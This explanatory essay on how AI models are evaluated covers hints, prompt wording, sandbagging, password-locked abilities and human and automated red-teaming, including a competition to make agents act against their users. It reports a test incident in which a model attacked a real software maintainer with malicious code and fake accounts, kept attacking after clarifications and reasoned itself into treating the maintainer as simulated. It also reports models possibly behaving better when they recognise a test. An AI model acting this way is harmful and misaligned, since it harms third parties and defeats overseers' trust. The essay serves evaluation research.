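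GPT-6.1 Sol solved 21 of 38 puzzles with hints and 17 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of 40 with hints and 14 without. In a group this small, luck alone would probably change the result of about two puzzles in each direction, so GPT-6.1 Sol's gain of four is only moderately convincing by itself. The evidence is stronger because both models improved and nearly all the improvement came on puzzles with two or more hints.

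### Eleven amounts of help

Van Adrichem and her colleagues varied the hints in much finer steps. They wrote out solutions without the final answer and gave models eleven different amounts of this text, from none to all of it. The problems included 60 from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 176 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each model attempted each of these problems ten times with each amount.

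In one version, the model saw only the beginning of the solution. In another, it saw the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly in both versions. It climbed steadily as the researchers uncovered more words, but the beginning of a solution helped little until most of it was shown. Half the solution is therefore a much bigger hint when the visible words are scattered at random than when they are the first half.

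Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at every level, and extra help had much the same effect as extra size. Leaving out some adjustments for the highest and lowest scores, the researchers described this with the formula

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)),

where *C* is the logarithm of the model's size or of the computation used to train it, *H* is the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the results. Because *aC* and *bH* are simply added together, a given amount of help is worth a fixed increase in *C*.

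This makes hints useful for prediction. Small models often score close to zero without help, so their unaided scores are of very little use for predicting how larger models of the same family will do. With hints they score above zero, so the researchers can fit the formula to the small models, then put in the size of a large one and set *H* to zero to forecast its score. The median error of such forecasts was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for forecasts that used only unaided scores. Unlike reading researchers, who want to predict how the same child will do next year, these researchers are predicting how a different, larger model will do now.

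Hints also separated models with nearly the same unaided scores, such as seven weak models that all scored below 1% on the AIME problems. A ranking from one hinted run per problem was about as accurate as one from five unaided runs. The ranking was most accurate when models saw 70% of the solution and much less accurate when they saw all of it, presumably because stronger models then had little left to do better. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, address the same problem by searching for prompts that each model passes about half the time, much as the Chilean reading test chose questions to suit the child.

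### When more information makes things worse

A score based on the least help needed makes sense only if more help never does harm. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) found that more help sometimes does harm. Their 19 tasks came from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model being tested received the program behind one record and had to make it as fast as the next record. Its score was the fraction of the improvement it recovered. For example, if the old program took ten minutes, the next record took eight and the model's version took nine, the model scored 0.5.

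The hints were pseudocode (a program-like outline of the changes), a plain-language description and a short paper. The table shows average scores for two models, each with five ways of organizing its attempts.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.40–0.43 | 0.07–0.20 |
| Description | 0.16–0.26 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Short paper | 0.12–0.25 | 0.09–0.20 |
| All three | 0.24–0.46 | 0.24–0.41 |

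Without hints, no model averaged more than 0.20. The three hints differ more in format than in how much help they offer, so it is not very surprising that the longest one helped o3-mini least. More surprisingly, o3-mini always did worse with the pseudocode and the description together than with the pseudocode alone, even though the description only added information.

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and broke the program, whereas without a hint it often left the program as it was. All three hints together helped it a lot, so a tester who stopped at the first would have wrongly concluded that hints were bad for this model. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well use hints better, which testers can check by running each hint separately.

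### Paying for help in bits

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures each piece of help by how much information it gives the model, rather than treating all hints as equal. It tests how close models can come to the main idea of a research paper they have not seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions and states how likely it thinks each answer is. A second model, which knows the paper, picks an answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help.

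In the paper's example, the model's question is which field the idea belongs to, and it gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. This answer is correct and counts as 1.74 bits. An answer given a probability close to 1 would count as almost 0 bits, and one given a probability of one in a thousand would count as about 10. On 87 recent papers, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits.

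Wen and colleagues also prove that a model that needs *K* bits on average would find the idea without help with a probability of at least 2^−*K*. This lower bound is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and about one in 10²¹ for 69.9 bits. The second bound is too low to be informative, because the true probability could be much higher. The number of bits is more useful for comparing models.

This method mixes scripted and tailored help. The information a model receives depends on the questions it asks, as it might in a conversation with Feuerstein, but the help is measured in bits by the same rule for every model. The examiner still has some influence, because the second model sometimes chooses a poor answer. Wen and colleagues therefore let it go back and try again, which adds to the bit count.

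### The same question in other words

A fixed prompt can also produce a misleading score for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *Augur* (2026), three models had to choose one of five permitted verdicts in 11 cases about product and policy changes. One model scored 73% with the prompt used in the finished product and 0% with a more general one. With the general prompt, the models gave verdicts that were not among the five, such as delaying a release. The girl who copied the shapes had a similar problem. Anyone who read the answers would have seen that the model was answering in the wrong form, but the scoring program could only mark them wrong.

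Estimates of how much wording matters differ widely. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that accuracy under different valid phrasings of the same problems spanned an average of 74.7 percentage points across eight models and three benchmarks. Rephrasing also lost more correct answers than it gained. In *PentestEval* (2025), rewording each prompt once changed the measures by an average of only 0.032 and did not change the main conclusions.

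The two results can both be right, because the gap between the best and worst phrasing can only grow as researchers try more phrasings, while a single rewording shows something closer to the usual change. A tester who wants to rank models can average over several phrasings, but one who worries about criminals has more reason to look for the best phrasing, since a determined criminal will look for it too.

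But the best of many phrasings will score well partly by luck. If the tester in the invented example tried twenty equally good phrasings without hints, the highest score would be about 24 on average, even though the model's expected score with each is 20. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the phrasing on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Choosing prompts freely can also distort rankings. *One prompt is not enough*, a 2026 study of small models that convert text into numbers for uses such as search, found that a suitable choice of prompts could put any of its six models in first place, including ones that normally came last.

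Grading instructions need the same care as hints. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of the instructions for a model that judged whether answers were harmful. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Two laboratories could therefore use identical questions and hints and still publish very different results if their grading instructions differed.

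### Failing on purpose

Most children who know they are taking a test try to do well, but a model might do badly on purpose, for example if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers call this sandbagging. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR reports that it noticed no signs of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but that sandbagging would not necessarily be visible there.

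Better hints are a poor defence against a model that fails deliberately, because it can ignore them. A prompt that contains half the solution may also make it more obvious that the task is a test. A model can also fail because it refuses to help with an attack. OpenAI therefore also ran its network tests on versions without refusals, which separates open refusal from inability.

*The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation techniques on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers tried to bring out the ability without the password. Because they knew it was there, they could attribute any failure to the technique. An examiner can't do this with a child, whose potential is not known in advance. A model that has learned to hide an ability by itself may behave differently from one trained with a password, so a technique that works in these tests may not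 work on it.

### What counts as the same help

The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as partly science and partly craft. Its checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, finding and fixing glaring failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. Here the researcher works much like an examiner who tailors help, reading what the model did and trying something else. The scripted part begins when the researcher settles on a prompt and runs it on all the tasks.

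METR's guidance on testing how well models work by themselves warns that testers can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat its failures as spurious. In *Augur*, it was fair to blame the prompt for verdicts that were not on the list, but the tester would have needed a better reason to excuse a wrong verdict chosen from the list.

Testers who compare two models also have to decide what counts as the same help. They can use the same words for both, which is easy to reproduce but may suit one model better. Or they can spend the same amount of time, say twenty hours, looking for a good prompt for each, which is fairer but makes the result depend on who does the searching. I would use the same set of several prompts to rank models, but judge whether a model is dangerous using the best prompt anyone can find.

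Even the best prompt is fixed once the test begins. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) uses a more flexible method, in which one model gives hints to another that is working on a programming problem. Human graders then judge whether each hint addressed the actual obstacle and revealed no more than necessary.

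## Adaptive human red-teaming of language models

In human red-teaming, a person tries to make a model fail or misbehave and decides what to try next after reading each reply. The testers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists such as doctors or security researchers, or members of the public competing for prizes. They usually know what kind of problem to look for but have to work out for themselves how to find it.

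Suppose an airline wants to know whether its chatbot ever promises customers money they are not owed. Its tester, Farida, used to work at a refunds desk. She asks about a cancelled flight, and the chatbot gives the correct rule. It also gives the correct rule for a delayed flight, but adds a vague remark about passengers who have used half of a return ticket. Half-used tickets caused most of the arguments at Farida's old job, so she asks about those next. The chatbot invents a rule and promises her £200. She asks the same question in three new conversations, and it makes the same promise in two of them. She saves all the conversations, with the date and model version, and notes which replies were wrong and why.

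Tomas's examiner also formed a suspicion from one answer and chose the next task to test it. Farida needed only three questions because she knew where refunds go wrong. Another tester might have read the same remark and moved on to asking about lost luggage. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites research suggesting that testers catch the failures their background has prepared them to expect.

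### A competition with prizes

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger exercise. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations held an online competition in which more than 500 participants tried to make AI agents do things the agents' users had not asked for. The participants faced ten models and five protective systems meant to prevent this, but did not know the models' real names or whether a protective system was switched on.

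Software checked whether each attempt had worked. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the length of the competitor's message. The shortest successful message on each challenge won $200, and the seven highest scorers won between $250 and $8,000. The researchers hoped the length penalty would keep people experimenting. It probably did, but it also gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep shortening the same message, although a developer would rather they found a second problem.

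The software sometimes made mistakes, so human judges ruled on appeals. Competitors will appeal when the software rejects a real success but hardly ever when it accepts a false one, so it matters that Nasr and colleagues say they also checked the successful attacks by hand.

### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one competitor succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run at it. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

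Whether testers adapt seems to matter more than whether they are human. The same researchers examined 12 defenses, most of which had blocked almost every attack in their designers' own tests. Those tests often used fixed lists of known attacks. Testers who adapted to each defense, whether people or programs, got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

Gaikwad reports that automated testers have found more problems than people on several standard benchmarks, and have done so faster and more cheaply. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes a program for testing AI agents, reports that generating a successful test cost ten cents or less on average. The range of risks the program covered kept growing as it generated more tests.

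The ten cents do not include a specialist's time. If a doctor who earns $60 an hour needs ten minutes to decide whether an answer is dangerous, checking it costs $10, a hundred times as much as generating it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automatic judges for this step, although the researchers would have preferred human judges. For some of their goals, only a specialist could have judged whether an answer was harmful.

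Gaikwad argues that the studies favouring people and those favouring programs measure different things. A benchmark starts from a list of harms someone has written. A program can search that list more thoroughly than a person, but it will not reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this with the cash machines of the early 1990s. Cryptographers judged such systems by their mathematics, but almost all the fraud came from faulty installation, programming mistakes and careless procedures.

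Gaikwad's own small experiment supports part of this argument. On 75 items from a standard benchmark, an open model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 unsafe answers out of 375 in five other languages. No native speakers checked the results, so some of the 35 may be errors in translation or judging. Programs did all the translating and judging in about two hours on one computer. A human came up with the idea of looking beyond English, and a program can often follow up such an idea with very little time and computing power.

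### When a tester finds nothing

Feuerstein's critics complained that the result depended on the examiner, and red-teaming success rates likewise depend on the tester as well as the model. In one of the competition's challenges, 9% of attempts succeeded against a model without protection and 24% against the same model with a protective system switched on. The system may have been useless, but it is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. More likely, different people made the attempts, or the same people had improved with practice.

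Nasr and colleagues warn that the competitors ranged from experts to beginners and put more effort into some scenarios than others. They also recommend giving human testers full details of any protective system, though their own competitors did not have these details. Budoff's objection about the examiner's contribution also applies. If Farida had asked the chatbot to repeat the sentence "You are owed £200" and it had complied, the airline would have learned nothing about how it handles refunds.

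A search that finds nothing is particularly hard to interpret. Three hundred conversations without a false promise would be good evidence if Farida had picked her questions at random from those customers ask. But she didn't, and if all three hundred were about cancelled flights, they would be weak evidence about other topics.

Something similar happened when Anthropic searched its logs, although this was not red-teaming. A mistake in setting up some hacking tests had connected its models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which a model had broken into somebody else's system. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had left out, so reading the first 141,000 more carefully would not have uncovered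 it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A model may also behave well only during the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the work, which left them little chance to sabotage it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the tests, adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the tests might not catch. When the institute later tested two newer models, neither began any sabotage, but it could not rule out that they had recognized the test.

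The statement "our testers found no serious problems" is almost useless to anyone else. Suppose the airline instead writes that two former refund clerks and a consumer lawyer spent 60 hours testing the 3 March version with its usual filters on. They held 900 conversations, a third of them about half-used tickets, and found four false promises, three of which recurred when they repeated the question. Another airline could then judge how thoroughly the testers had looked, what they had left untested and whether the result still applied to the version it was about to buy.

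*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests similar figures for programs. The researchers give the program a fixed number of queries and measure how quickly it finds confirmed problems, how many of six threat categories these cover, and how serious and new they are. Experts check a sample for false alarms, and further trials show how many of the problems recur. Human testers could report most of these figures too, but the number of attempts is harder to compare because a program may make thousands in the time a person needs to write one thoughtful message.

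### An attack that nobody was looking for

In July 2026, the UK institute came across a serious problem while testing how well several models could hack. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately connected them to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

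According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. In 10 of the institute's 122 runs of the challenge, an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

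In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by tampering with software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

The task was fixed, with nothing tailored to Mythos 5 by an examiner, and the surprise came from how much freedom the model had in carrying it out. A program that checked only whether the model had found the hidden data would have missed the attack. The number of runs also mattered, because if Mythos 5 makes such an attack once in 43 runs, a test of ten runs has only about a one-in-five chance of revealing it.

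### Replaying the decision

Once researchers at the institute knew what to look for, they could turn this one event into an experiment. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether it had attacked because it took the maintainer to be part of the exercise.

During long tasks, models periodically replace the full record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had the model continue from there. They changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones, then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that the attack would affect real people.

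The experiment had nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications in steps of two, with 25 runs at each. The researchers picked the clarifications for each run at random. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

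With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers also counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When they added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These rates are approximate because there were only 25 runs. A model that continues 89% of the time would continue in all 25 runs in about one of every twenty such experiments, and 3 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. Still, the difference between the model's answers and its actions is far too large to be due to chance.

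The clarifications work rather like graduated prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote some of them in response to the mistaken reasons Mythos 5 gave when they questioned it. They chose the clarifications at random and averaged the results, so the experiment shows how much the number of clarifications mattered, but not which ones mattered most.

The result of 25 out of 25 measures how often Mythos 5 continued an attack that was under way, not how often it would start one in a new test. When the replay began, the model had already posted a deceptive message on the maintainer's project, and the summary still listed the malicious code among its possible next steps.

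The researchers also replayed the scenario with other models. In their main comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. This result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

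Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use them too. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

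Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another model, which reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen since the start of the replay, judged that the evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of the 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which fits the results well. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that allowed the model to finish its task, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

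### Models that test other models

A replay of one event cannot show how common such attacks are, so the researchers also tested eight models in 100 new scenarios. They used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, in which one model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor starts from a written scenario and responds to whatever the other model does, including with made-up results of that model's actions.

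In these scenarios, each model got a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
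| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The July attack was evidently not a freak event, but the ranking is somewhat uncertain. Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often if the runs had been longer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results as made up in 89% of runs, and the model might act differently with results it didn't identify as made up.

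The low rates are also uncertain. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may be safer or just better at recognizing a test. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't complete an attack, so its 0% rate may rise if those obstacles disappear.

Researchers can inspect an automated tester much more closely than a human one. They can save the scenario, both models' messages, the invented results and all the settings, then run everything again or restart from any point. They can also have a second auditor test the same model from scratch.

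The same scenario still produces a different session each time, because the auditor writes new replies and a model that takes a different first step will see different results. Session length also varies. Among the runs that used all 200 of the auditor's turns, GPT-6 Astra typically took 146 turns and Mythos 5 took 196, which gave Mythos 5 about a third more opportunities to misbehave. The researchers could make the auditor repeat its recorded messages, but these would soon stop making sense if the model departed from the recorded session.

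*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) measures how much automated testers vary when several models repeatedly attack the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs and fully broke in on 56% of runs, while Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 85%. The study recommends GPT-4o-mini for finding many weaknesses and Gemini Flash-Lite for confirming a known one. However, the 98 routes might be the same few steps in different orders, so counting separate weaknesses would better measure what a tester found.

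The choice of auditor may also affect the results. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 as the auditor in all their Petri tests and also to classify the results. Another auditor might simulate the internet more convincingly, or lose track of the scenario sooner, which would change the percentages for the same tested models. Repeating some of the scenarios with a different auditor would show how large this effect is.

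### Where the comparison with children fails

A child usually wants to solve the puzzle, and the examiner wants the child to succeed. A red-teamer looks for behaviour that the developer trained the model to avoid, so the tester succeeds when the model fails. Success after only one hint or message therefore has opposite meanings in the two settings, showing that a child is learning well but that a model is badly protected.

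A child who knows about the test usually tries harder, as the examiner hopes, but a model that detects the test may behave better than it would with real users, which a red-teamer does not want.

One striking result can be important in both fields, but it is less adequate for assessing a model. If Tomas solves a hard puzzle alone, his teacher knows that he can reason that way and can build on it. If a chatbot makes one false promise, the airline knows that the chatbot can make such errors, but not whether they will affect one customer in ten or one in a million. Farida's discovery therefore needs a scripted follow-up with many repetitions, as the attack on the maintainer did.

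The July test was more like a child's assessment than most red-teaming is, because the institute wanted to see how well the models could hack and Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about its reasoning, its effort to complete the task led it to attack a stranger. More time and freedom often improve a determined child's work, but they may also lead such a model to behave more harmfully.
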